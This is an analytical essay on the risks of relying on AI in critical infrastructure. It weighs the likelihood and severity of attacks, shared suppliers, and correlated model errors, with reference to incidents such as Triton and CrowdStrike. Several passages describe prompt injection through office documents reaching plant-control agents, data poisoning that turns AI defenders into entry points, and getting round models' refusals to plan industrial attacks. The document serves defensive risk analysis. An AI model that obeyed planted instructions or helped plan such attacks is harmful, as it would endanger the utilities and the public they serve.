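Prompt injection weakens the argument that attackers would prefer easier routes to attacking the AI, because it requires neither access to the model's gradients nor special training in machine learning. Even the low success rate against the most resistant model in the public competition would be enough for an attacker who can send a maintenance department as many emails as they like.

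An agent that can place orders and change settings is in effect another account on the network, and outsiders can send it instructions without stealing a password.

The attacker at Monterrey controlled office computers but could not get into OT. If the utility had run an agent that read office documents and could also send commands to the plant (there is no indication that it did), the attacker could have tried planting an instruction in one of those documents. A firewall between the two networks would not have blocked the resulting commands if the operator had already allowed the agent's commands through.

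This reply is based on experiments and reasoning, since none of the attacks described above used prompt injection against a utility. An operator can also remove most of the danger by giving the agent no way to act on operational technology, so attacking through an agent is easy only where someone has chosen to give it that access.

### How attackers' own AI changes the comparison

AI has made some attacks on infrastructure easier. Mueller told Axios that attackers once might have had to obtain an industrial device or study its manuals before they could attack it successfully. According to the Siemens advisory, AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to write working attack scripts. Both accounts concern ordinary routes, however, and if AI helps attackers more with those routes than with attacking AI models, they have even less reason to target the models.

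Attackers could still switch to attacking the AI if both routes became cheaper by the same proportion. Suppose an ordinary break-in costs $50,000 and has an expected gain of $200,000, while corrupting a model costs $100,000 and has an expected gain of $240,000 because the victim takes longer to notice. Ignoring penalties, the break-in has the higher payoff, at $150,000 against $140,000. If AI then halves both costs, corrupting the model has the higher payoff, at $190,000 against $175,000. As attacks get cheaper, the choice depends more on what each can achieve.

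The cybersecurity company Frenos tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that the researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 of which required a complete attack plan. Each model received information about possible targets and had to plan the steps towards a given objective. Three of the ten produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts.

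Among the other models, three that the researchers considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the strongest foreign one succeeded in 36.2% and the strongest American one in 5.2%. The low scores might reflect a lack of ability or refusals to help. If the models lacked the ability, attackers would have to wait for more capable ones, but they might be able to get round refusals in the existing models.

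Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the tests or find out whether criminals have access to the three best models. The company also sells security to the operators its results would worry. More importantly, planning an attack is much easier than carrying it out. A plan that is complete on paper can still fail because a valve has been replaced, a password has changed or an operator is paying attention. The attacker at Monterrey had capable models but got no further than the office network.

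The tests could also understate what attackers can do. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said the researchers had used a fairly simple setup to guide the models, and that a better one could have improved the results. A test of written plans also doesn't measure attackers' ability to correct a plan as they go. Even a clumsy attempt may do damage, because some industrial equipment reacts badly to unexpected commands.

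The route the plans took matters for the third premise. Frenos tested attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment, so its results are further evidence that conventional attacks are getting easier. They don't measure how much AI helps someone poison a forecasting model or deceive an AI agent.

### The lack of confirmed attacks on AI in operations

If attacking AI were a good way to attack infrastructure, we would expect to find cases of it. Raff and colleagues looked for real attacks on machine learning of any kind. They drew mainly on a public list kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and added well-known papers that claimed to be practical. This gave them eight cases, including the evasion of a spam filter and the theft of tax money from a government. None concerned the operation of a power grid or waterworks. Several were experiments,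 or weaknesses that researchers had found and reported to the company affected.

But the review probably missed some of the easiest attacks, because it excluded cases in which people did all the work by hand, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to produce racist messages. The review is therefore weak evidence about whether attackers would use simple tricks against a utility's assistant. It also dates from 2023, before operators had many language-model agents for attackers to target.

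Poor detection could hide other cases. An operator whose forecasts drift may retrain the model without checking whether someone caused the drift. Even after a conspicuous failure, the cause can be unclear. When outages hit American banks, government networks and air travel in November 2026, the FBI sent cyber specialists to investigate from the start, and officials had to tell Congress that the causes were maintenance and technical changes. Few utilities could get that much help investigating a bad forecast. Those that did find an attack might prefer not to disclose it.

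Suppose that each attack on an AI component has a 5% chance of being discovered, recognised as an attack and made public. If there were 20 attacks in a year, the chance that none became public would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 attacks, it would be about 0.6%. On these invented figures, a year without a public case would be strong evidence against frequent attacks but only weak evidence against occasional ones.

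The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence about attacks that shut something down. If sabotage stopped a plant's scheduling AI, staff would notice, and customers might too, so the chance of discovery would be far higher than 5%.

Attackers may also have had few opportunities so far to control a plant through its AI. Operators have mostly kept AI in advisory roles, so in most plants an exposed controller gives an attacker more power over the process than any AI component does. Attackers' past choices are therefore a poor guide to what they would do at a plant where an AI agent runs the pumps and the controllers are properly secured.

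## How much harm an attack on one operator can do

The fourth premise in the case for special protection is that a successful attack does more harm when the operator relies on AI. This premise is about how severe a successful attack is, which is separate from how likely an attack is. A blackout that costs a city $20 million is equally severe whether such attacks happen every year or once a century.

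No single unit measures the severity of an attack. Lives matter most, but deaths are hard to attribute to an attack, since a patient who dies during a power cut might have died anyway. Estimating harm in money lets us compare different kinds, although any figure for a day without water is rough. Recovery time shows how long the disruption lasts but not how many people it affects.

Customer-hours combine the two by multiplying the number of customers without service by the hours they go without it. A million customers without power for one hour and 10,000 without it for 100 hours both come to a million customer-hours. The longer outage is probably worse, because food spoils and backup generators run out of fuel. It therefore helps to report scale and duration separately, as SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) recommends for power cuts. (SANS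 trains security staff, and E-ISAC is a body through which North American electricity companies share information about threats.)

### A simple model of severity

For a single operator, a rough model of severity in dollars is

S = au + bf + R

where a is the harm per day while nobody has noticed the attack, u is the number of days it goes unnoticed, b is the harm per day of outage, f is the number of days until the fallback works, and R is the cost of repairs.

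The invented utility from the extortion example loses $2 million for every day that its scheduling AI is down. If an attacker shuts the AI down, staff notice at once, so u is zero. Leaving repairs aside, the attack costs the utility $20 million if the fallback takes ten days to start and $2 million if it takes one.

The attacker could instead corrupt the schedules slightly, so that the utility wastes $300,000 a day running generators it doesn't need. If staff discover the problem after 30 days and take the AI out of service, the utility has already lost $9 million when the same outage as before begins. The total loss is then $29 million or $11 million, depending on whether the outage costs $20 million or $2 million.

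| Attack | Ten-day fallback | One-day fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Availability attack | $20 million | $2 million |
| Integrity attack, undetected for 30 days | $29 million | $11 million |

Shortening the fallback from ten days to one reduces the harm from the availability attack by 90%, but from the integrity attack by only 62%. The fallback doesn't reduce the first $9 million of harm from the integrity attack, because staff don't switch to it until they know that something is wrong. With a one-day fallback, more than four-fifths of the harm from the integrity attack occurs before anyone notices the attack.

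Running the old scheduling method every day alongside the AI could shorten the time an attack goes undetected, but the old method would then serve as an independent check rather than a fallback.

*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a paper from the Georgetown centre CSET, describes a similar trade-off for attackers who want to cause physical damage. They have to disturb the industrial process and keep staff from stopping them in time. If they black out the control-room screens, staff know that something is wrong, so the attackers must do the damage quickly. False readings give the attackers more time, but the readings have to remain convincing while staff work with them.

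To test the fourth premise, we have to compare the utility with what it would have been if it didn't rely on AI. Reliance could increase every term in the model. The fallback takes longer if staff have lost the skill to schedule by hand, or if too few staff remain. An integrity attack lasts longer if nobody checks the AI's schedules against anything else. The daily harm is greater if the AI controls more of the plant. Repairs cost more if engineers have to find corrupted training data instead of reinstalling a program.

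Installing AI does not automatically cause any of these increases. An availability attack costs the utility $2 million if it still practises manual scheduling, and $20 million if it has let that fallback decay.

Among other simplifications, the model treats every day of an outage as equally harmful, but a waterworks with a full tank may suffer no harm for the first six hours and a great deal after that. It also assumes the harm ends once the fallback works, although manual operation may be slower and more expensive than the normal system.

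### Restoring power by hand

Attacks in Ukraine, Saudi Arabia and Norway show what limits the harm. The attackers targeted circuit breakers, safety controllers and a valve, not AI, so the cases are direct evidence about the limits on physical damage but only indirect evidence about how AI might change those limits.

On 23 December 2015, intruders used the control software of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine to open circuit breakers. They disconnected at least 27 substations and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. According to SANS and E-ISAC, these were the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power cuts.

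The intruders also tried to make the blackout last. They locked dispatchers out of their workstations and wiped computers. They permanently disabled communication equipment at substations, so the dispatchers could not have closed the breakers remotely even with working computers.

The companies sent staff to the substations, where they switched the equipment to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS reported in an early analysis that all customers had power again within three to six hours. By that estimate, the harm was at most about 1.35 million customer-hours. The attackers had tried hard to increase f, the time until the fallback worked, but manual operation kept it to a few hours.

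How severe the attack was depends on whose losses count. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the blackout was short and reached only a small share of the country's customers. They thought the three companies would probably rate it as high or critical.

The companies also took much longer to recover than their customers did. NDTV reported that the affected sites were still running "under constrained operations" more than two months later. Operating this way could cost a company more than the outage did. If the utility in the example spent an extra $50,000 a day for 60 days after restoring service, it would lose another $3 million, more than the $2 million it lost during a one-day outage.

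Automation seems to have made the attack possible. SANS and E-ISAC thought the three companies were especially interesting targets because their dispatchers could open breakers at many substations remotely, though nobody outside the attacking group knows why it chose them.

Losing the control software would not by itself have caused a blackout. SANS's analyst had seen many utilities lose such software temporarily without an outage, because a grid keeps supplying power until something changes its state. The same should be true of AI. A utility might lose an AI component that only advises its dispatchers and still supply power, but an attacker who took over one with the authority to open breakers could cut power to whole districts.

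The Ukrainian case comes closest to supporting the fourth premise through a warning from SANS that utilities more reliant on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, similarly worry that AI will gradually replace human workers, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene or reverse course. Both are expert judgements, without a measurement of how much longer a heavily automated utility would take to recover.

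A utility can automate heavily and still have a manual fallback if it keeps paying for one. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* reports that US rules require gas pipeline operators to have a rehearsed way of returning to manual operation.

### Independent safety systems

Workers cannot restore a refinery by hand after an explosion, so refineries have a safety instrumented system, a set of controllers that shuts equipment down safely in an emergency. If the system is independent of the ordinary controls, it can still act when those controls are wrong. In 2017 attackers used malicious software known as Triton to target the safety system at the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia.

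American prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute over the attack. They allege that he and others designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while it appeared to be running normally (Department of Justice, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*). This would have been an integrity attack on the equipment meant to limit the damage when other controls fail. Instead, Triton caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down.

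The Triton malware shut down a refinery twice. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) recounts that the first time, on 2 June 2017, Triton accidentally shut down one safety controller, which stopped the refinery for seven days. Engineers blamed a mechanical failure and restarted the refinery, and the attackers stayed in the network for another two months.

On 4 August, six controllers triggered a second shutdown. It lasted ten days and cost the refinery about $938,000 in revenue, not counting the cost of the investigation. Neither shutdown caused physical damage, but Dragos believed the attack could have wrecked equipment and killed people.

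The safety system's redundant processors compare their program code, and when that comparison failed, the controllers shut the plant down for the second time. The control-room engineers had noticed nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*.

The safety system protected people and equipment, but the shutdown interrupted production for 17 days. The protection was partly luck. Cary and Cebul attribute the shutdown to a mistake in the malicious code, without which the attackers would have gained access to the safety controllers and could have caused physical damage. An independent safety system can also limit the physical damage from a corrupted AI component, but the operator may still lose a lot of money because even a safe shutdown is an outage.

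The model of severity also misses that undetected attackers can be dangerous even while they do little immediate harm, as happened with Triton. There are no reports of damage to the refinery during the two months between the shutdowns, so the daily harm, a, was close to zero. But the attackers used the time to test their software, and the attack that followed could have been far worse than the first.

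Better detection might have prevented the second shutdown. Idaho National Laboratory identified 41 signs of the attack that appeared before that shutdown, and judged 14 of them relatively likely to be noticed. The laboratory estimates that staff could have understood and responded to the attack in less than ten days if they had noticed these signs earlier.

### Mechanical limits and slow processes

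On 7 April 2025, hackers fully opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, western Norway, and nobody noticed for four hours. heise online's *Cyberattack* reports that they got in with a weak password. The head of Norway's police security service later blamed Russian hackers, according to ArcticToday.

The valve that attackers opened at a Norwegian dam released 497 litres a second more than the required minimum, but officials said the riverbed could have carried up to 20,000 litres a second, according to *Threat Actors’ Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025) from WaterISAC, which shares threat information among water utilities. Over four hours, the extra flow came to about 7 million litres, or nearly three Olympic swimming pools. Nobody was hurt, and nothing was damaged. The Record reported that the small dam serves a fishery and is not part of the power grid.

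The hackers had complete control of the valve and went undetected for four hours, but they did almost no harm because the valve, even fully open, released too little water to flood the river. If they had opened a large floodgate for that long, people downstream could have drowned.

Some mechanical limits hold however badly the software behaves. Cary and Cebul give the example of a pressure-release valve on a pipeline. The valve isn't connected to the network, so a cyberattack can't disable it. If false readings led an AI controller to raise the pressure too far, the valve would still open.

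Interfering with other equipment can do more harm. In October 2026, hackers interfered with refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling food, damaging equipment and reportedly starting fires, according to Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*. There is no confirmed evidence that AI was involved.

Slow processes also limit harm because they give people time to act, as a waterworks' storage tank does. But supply and demand in an electricity grid have to match from moment to moment, so a bad command may do damage before anyone can correct it.

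Reliance on AI can weaken these protections without any attack. Suppose a waterworks comes to rely on accurate AI forecasts and keeps its tank half full to save on pumping. If a full tank lasts six hours, the town has only three hours of water when the AI fails. An operator could also replace a mechanical cut-off with software, or connect the AI and the safety system to the same sensors. A corrupted AI component then does more harm because fewer independent safeguards limit it.

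Physical limits also can't stop errors that stay within a plant's safe range. A relief valve, for example, can't prevent a utility from wasting $300,000 a day on generators it doesn't need. This kind of integrity attack is therefore more likely to cause financial losses than deaths.

### The harm that AI prevents

The best objection to the fourth premise is that AI can also reduce the harm from attacks. Operators can use it to watch for intruders, find software flaws before attackers do, and fix them faster. If AI did these jobs well enough, an operator that relied on it heavily might suffer less from attacks than one that used none.

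If AI monitoring exposed the corrupted schedules after five days instead of 30, the utility in the example would lose $1.5 million before discovery instead of $9 million. It would save that $7.5 million however long its fallback takes. At Petro Rabigh, a detector that connected the signs of intrusion might have prevented the second shutdown, although nobody has shown that it would have.

In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. The systems found 54 and patched 43, according to DARPA. They took 45 minutes on average to patch a flaw, and each successful task cost about $152.

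DARPA's announcement of the results gives success rates of 86% for finding flaws and 68% for patching them. These percentages match a total of 63 challenges, the number given in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* by ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Measured against all 70 planted flaws, the rates are 77% and 61%. Both sets of rates are much higher than those DARPA reported for the semifinal a year earlier, when the systems found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%.

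This is better evidence than a security company's claims about its own product, because the organisers planted the flaws and so knew which ones the systems missed. But DARPA, which worked with AI companies on the competition, had an interest in its success.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them. DARPA then offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to look for flaws in important open-source software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These finds show that the systems can work outside a competition, but the share of real flaws they catch is unknown because nobody knows how many there are.

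Writing patches faster may do little to shorten the time operators stay vulnerable. An ARPA-H official told reporters that health-care organisations take 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. If writing the patch took 30 of those 491 days and AI cut that to 45 minutes, a hospital would still be exposed for about 461 days. OT operators, who can rarely stop their equipment, often face similar delays.

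Finding flaws in advance also mostly makes a successful attack less likely rather than less severe. If a utility patches a flaw before anyone uses it, an attack through that flaw fails, but an attacker who gets in some other way does as much harm as before. Faster patching reduces severity only where it shortens recovery, for example when a plant can't safely restart until engineers have fixed the flaw the attacker used. The competition therefore doesn't refute the fourth premise, although it is relevant to whether AI makes infrastructure safer overall.

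An operator can also get many of these benefits without relying on AI to run its plant. A utility could use AI to check its software for flaws and watch its network while people keep scheduling its generators. These benefits are a good reason to adopt defensive AI, but they don't reduce the harm of losing an AI scheduler that nobody can replace.

### AI defenders as targets

BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, argues that attackers could use data poisoning to disable an AI system that defends a network, or to turn it into an entry point. This claim is based on reasoning rather than a test, but it follows from what such systems do. They have to read data that an intruder may control, and they may have permission to change many parts of the network they protect.

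Those permissions determine what an attacker could do with an AI defender. If the defender can only raise alerts, the attacker can make it miss an intrusion or raise so many false alarms that staff stop paying attention. Cary and Cebul described both dangers in 2020. If the defender can also disconnect controllers, an attacker who deceives it might cause an outage without reaching the controllers. If the defender can install patches, an attacker who corrupts it could use it to install their own changes throughout the plant.

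Limiting an AI defender to raising alerts is safer, but the response might then come too late. BlueDot argues that as attacks get faster, operators may have only minutes to respond and may have to let AI make critical decisions. The AI would then have more authority when people have the least time to check it. This argument is strongest for attacks that do damage quickly. It applies much less to a corrupted schedule that loses money over a month, because a person has plenty of time to act on an alert.

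### When AI defence reduces total harm

To judge the overall effect of an AI defender, we have to bring likelihood back in. Over a year, the defender reduces expected harm if

p₀S₀ − p₁S₁ > qD + K.

On the left, p₀ is the probability of a successful attack without the defender and S₀ is its severity, while p₁ and S₁ are the same quantities with the defender in place. On the right, q is the probability that someone turns the defender against the operator, D is the harm that would result, and K is the yearly cost of running the defender.

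Suppose the utility with the ten-day fallback has a 4% chance each year of suffering the $29 million integrity attack, for an expected annual loss of $1.16 million. If an AI defender reduces that chance to 3% and the undetected period from 30 days to five, the attack would cost $21.5 million. The expected annual loss would fall to $645,000, a saving of $515,000 a year.

In this invented example, the defender costs $100,000 a year to run. It can also disconnect controllers, and there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker tricks it into causing a ten-day outage. That risk adds an expected loss of $200,000 a year, but the utility is still $215,000 a year better off than it would be without the defender. The defender remains worthwhile as long as the chance of such an attack succeeding is below about 2% a year.

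The AI defender can raise the utility's expected costs if the utility comes to depend on it and stops practising the fallback. If the fallback then takes 20 days, an ordinary attack costs $41.5 million and an outage caused through the defender costs $40 million. The total expected cost rises to about $1.75 million a year, compared with $1.16 million before the utility had any AI defence, even though attacks are rarer and staff discover them sooner.

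## When many operators share the same AI

If only one utility uses a particular AI scheduler, an attack on the scheduler harms only that utility and the people it serves. If 50 utilities have bought the same scheduler, an attacker who corrupts it at the supplier can harm all of them on the same day. Operators can also fail together without having a supplier in common:

- Common-mode failure: many operators fail at once because they share one component or supplier. For example, a faulty update stops every utility that uses the scheduler.
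- Cascade: a failure spreads from one system to others that depend on it. A blackout stops the pumps at a waterworks, and a hospital then runs short of water, although the three organisations may have no software in common.
- Similar errors: operators use models that different companies built separately, but the models make the same mistake, perhaps because they learned from much the same data.

A utility can avoid a common-mode failure by using a different supplier from other operators, but that supplier's AI may still make similar errors. Using a different supplier also doesn't protect the utility from a cascade, for which it needs something like a full water tank or a backup generator.

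### Fifty operators and one supplier

Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 50 operators has a 2% chance each year that an attacker compromises its AI. On average one operator a year suffers a compromise, since 50 × 0.02 = 1. If the operators use unrelated systems, so that the chances are independent, the probability that exactly k of them suffer one in a given year is

P(k) = C(50, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

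where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k operators out of 50. In 92% of years, no more than two operators have a compromise. The probability of ten or more in the same year is about 5 in 100 million.

Now suppose all 50 depend on one supplier, which also has a 2% chance of being compromised each year, and anyone who controls the supplier controls every customer's AI. The average is still one operator failure a year, but in 98% of years no operator fails, and in the other 2% all 50 fail together.

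Sharing a supplier would also make it harder for the operators to learn how much danger they were in. With separate systems, at least one compromise in a decade would be almost certain. With the shared supplier, the probability of a decade without any is 82%, so ten years without a compromise would be weak evidence that the arrangement was safe.

A real compromise might not reach all 50 customers, because some would have delayed the last update or set up the software differently. The harm would also depend on each operator's fallback.

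### What a shared supplier is worth to an attacker

Suppose that an attacker could extract $5 million from each of the 50 operators, the same ransom as in the extortion example with a ten-day fallback. An attack on the supplier has a 1% chance of success, costs $2 million and carries an expected penalty of $20,000. Using the same payoff formula as before, the attacker can expect

0.01 × 50 × $5,000,000 − $2,000,000 − $20,000 = +$480,000.

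With 40 customers, the attacker would lose $20,000 on average from the same attack, and with 41 the attacker would make $30,000. An operator can therefore face more danger because other companies chose the same supplier, even if the operator relies on its AI no more than before.

This calculation's main weakness is that it assumes the attacker can collect from every victim. If the supplier instead paid a single ransom of $22 million, as Change Healthcare's owner did, the attacker would lose an average of $1.8 million per attempt. A government that wants to disrupt 50 utilities at once doesn't have this problem, because it isn't trying to collect a ransom.

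When operators share a model, attackers also don't have to study each plant's model separately, which weakens the argument that mass attacks on AI cost too much. If working out how to mislead a scheduler costs $150,000 and 50 utilities use the same one, the cost per utility is $3,000, plus the cost of reaching each utility's data.

ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* describes how an attacker put malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers, in July 2025. ARI is an advocacy group that wants the US government to treat AI as critical infrastructure. Amazon distributed the altered version through a popular marketplace. The product had 964,000 installations, though not all of them necessarily received that version, and a syntax error kept the instructions from running. The target was a programming tool rather than a system that ran a plant,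 but the attacker reached its users through the supplier without breaking into their networks.

### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024 a fault at one supplier disrupted hospitals, banks and airlines at the same time, with no attacker involved. The event is evidence of how much harm a single supplier's failure can do.

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that watches computers for signs of an intrusion. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released a routine update meant to gather data on new attack techniques, but the update crashed Windows computers, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices.

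CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes Falcon as using AI and machine learning to protect customers, but the update caused the crash, not a wrong output from a model. The case is therefore evidence about shared software in general, though an AI component that receives automatic updates could fail in the same way.

The 8.5 million devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributed the wide effects to CrowdStrike's use by enterprises that run many critical services. A supplier's overall market share is therefore a poor guide to how much harm its failure could do.

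The best-known loss estimate comes from Parametrix, a company that sells insurance against digital outages. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) puts the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. It estimates that the outage affected 125 of them, with very uneven losses:

| Sector | Estimated direct loss |
|---|---|
| Health care | $1.938 billion |
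| Banking | $1.149 billion |
| Airlines (six companies) | About $860 million |
| Manufacturing (130 companies) | $36 million |

The airlines lost about 0.46% of their annual revenue, and the manufacturers about 0.001%. The estimate doesn't show how much of the difference came from fewer manufacturers using Falcon and how much from manufacturers being able to keep working without their computers.

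Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the losses, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. CyberCube, which also analyses cyber risk, put insured losses at between $400 million and $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive. Parametrix's figures leave out smaller firms and most of the world. It published them five days after the outage, when many companies had probably not finished counting their losses.

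Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the disruption at US hospitals with internet scans they had set up to detect ransomware attacks. They detected disruptions at 759 (34%) of the 2,232 hospitals they had data for, all of which used the same brand of electronic health records. Of the 1,098 affected services they examined, 239 were directly related to patient care, including access to medical scans and fetal monitoring. Most outages they could time lasted less than six hours, but about 8% lasted more than 48.

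Scans from outside can't show whether staff had a workaround or whether any patient was harmed, and the researchers didn't confirm the cause at each hospital. But the timing is hard to explain without the update. In one of their two sets of scans, outages rose from an average of six a day before the update to 128 that day.

Recovery was slow partly because, as Tully and colleagues explain, someone needed direct access to each crashed computer to repair it. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon to come back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

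An attacker with the same access could have done worse, for example by wiping the computers or striking when hospitals were already short of staff. But an attacker would first have had to get past CrowdStrike's security, which the company's own faulty update didn't have to do. We can therefore learn a lot from the outage about how severe such an attack could be, but almost nothing about how likely it is.

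### The monoculture argument

Security specialists had warned about this kind of failure two decades earlier. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) compared the world's reliance on Microsoft Windows to a farm's reliance on a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda, which copy themselves from one computer to the next, spread quickly because nearly every machine they reached had the same flaws.

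Geer and colleagues distinguish redundancy from diversity. A waterworks with two identical servers can survive a random hardware fault in one of them, but it needs a server of a different kind to survive an attack that works on both. Geer and colleagues call the spread of a worm "cascade failure", but it is closer to a common-mode failure in the sense used here, since the machines fail because they are alike.

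They also thought that shared flaws would stay unpatched longest where reliability mattered most. Operators of critical infrastructure can't install a patch casually, because it might cause a failure. The Slammer worm struck six months after the release of a patch that would have stopped it.

They proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government. The trade association that published the paper had warned against Microsoft's dominance during the antitrust case against the company, but it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

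The CrowdStrike outage supports the argument that operators who share software can fail together, since organisations that didn't use Falcon kept their computers running. But the proposed limit on operating systems wouldn't have applied to Falcon, which is a security product, and it wouldn't apply to an AI model that runs on several operating systems. Governments would need to find the shared component before they could limit it.

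For AI, that component may be a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies build products on. Fifty utilities could buy assistants from 50 suppliers and still depend on the same model. ARI points out that only a handful of companies develop foundation models and that the models' training data overlaps substantially. It also cites a National Institute of Standards and Technology warning that using the same model for many important decisions makes correlated failures more likely.

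### When everyone chooses the better algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can leave firms worse off even without an attack or other shock. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, it can be in each firm's own interest to use the algorithm even though both would be better off if neither did.

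To illustrate the result with invented numbers, suppose two utilities each need a repair crew and only one of the three available crews is good. A utility's own staff rank the good crew first 60% of the time, second 25% and last 15%. The algorithm is more accurate, ranking the good crew first 65% of the time, second 23% and last 12%.

If both utilities use the algorithm, one of them hires the good crew unless the algorithm ranks it last, so they hire it 88% of the time. If each utility makes its own ranking, the one that chooses first hires the good crew 60% of the time. In the remaining 40% of cases, a bad crew is gone, and the second utility's independent ranking puts the good crew ahead of the other bad one 72.5% of the time. (This assumes that staff are equally likely to overrate either bad crew.) Together they hire the good crew

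0.6 + 0.4 × 0.725 = 89%

of the time. Independent rankings do slightly better because the second utility can correct the first one's mistake.

Yet both utilities have a reason to switch to the algorithm. When neither uses it, each gets the good crew 44.5% of the time. If one switches alone, its chance rises to 47.8% and the other's falls to 42.7%. The other can then raise its chance to 44.0% by switching too. Both end up with a 44.0% chance, which is lower than if neither had switched.

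The loss in this example is small, and it may be small in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose in this way and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk. The effect also depends on operators competing for the same people or things. Two waterworks that forecast demand in different towns don't compete, so sharing an accurate forecast doesn't cause them this kind of loss.

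### Different models, same mistakes

An operator might hope to avoid these problems by buying a model from a different company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by HuggingFace. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong, because two good models will agree on the right answers.

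When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Had they chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions had nine wrong answers, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across different companies and architectures. Operators who all buy the best models may therefore get less diversity than operators who buy mediocre ones. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

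These figures are limited evidence about infrastructure. They come from exam-style questions, some of which may have one especially tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key. The researchers also found correlated errors when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, but they didn't test control-room tasks. They studied accidental mistakes, so the results don't show how often an attack designed for one model would work on another.

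Similar errors make a second model less useful as a check. Suppose, with mostly invented figures, that a control-room assistant is wrong 5% of the time. The operator compares each answer with a second model's and investigates any disagreement. If the second model is also wrong on half of the first one's errors, and they then give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on Helm, the share of answers that are wrong without anyone noticing is

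0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5%.

If the second model were wrong 5% of the time independently of the first, and picked among three wrong answers at random, the share would be about 0.08%. The second model still catches 70% of the errors, so it may be worth having. But an operator who assumed the errors were independent would underestimate the share by a factor of 18.

Adding more models may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote may have done worse partly because weaker models' votes counted as much as the best model's. A pressure gauge or an older statistical forecast may be a better check than another language model,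 because it goes wrong for different reasons.

### The case for sharing

A single supplier may be much better at defending an AI system than 50 operators would be, because it can spread the cost of a good security team among its customers. Geer and colleagues criticised monoculture but accepted part of this argument. They thought society could protect a unique and valuable target because everyone knows where it is and can concentrate defences around it.

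Suppose that the supplier's yearly chance of compromise is 0.2%, a tenth of what each operator would face alone:

| Arrangement | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 separate systems, 2% each | 1 | 64% | About 5 in 100 million |
| One supplier, 2% | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| One supplier, 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The better supplier cuts the expected number of failures tenfold, but in the one year in 500 when its system fails, all 50 operators still fail together. Whether the shared system is better overall depends on how much more harm simultaneous failures do than isolated ones. If an isolated failure costs an operator $10 million, separate systems cost the group an average of $10 million a year. The shared system costs less unless a simultaneous failure does more than $5 billion of damage, or $100 million per operator.

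A failure could harm each operator more when all of them fail at once. A utility in trouble can normally borrow crews and equipment from its neighbours, but not if they have the same problem. But a supplier that finds a fix may be able to repair every customer's system centrally. Parametrix concluded that businesses using cloud-based systems recovered faster from the CrowdStrike outage than those that depended on physical computers.

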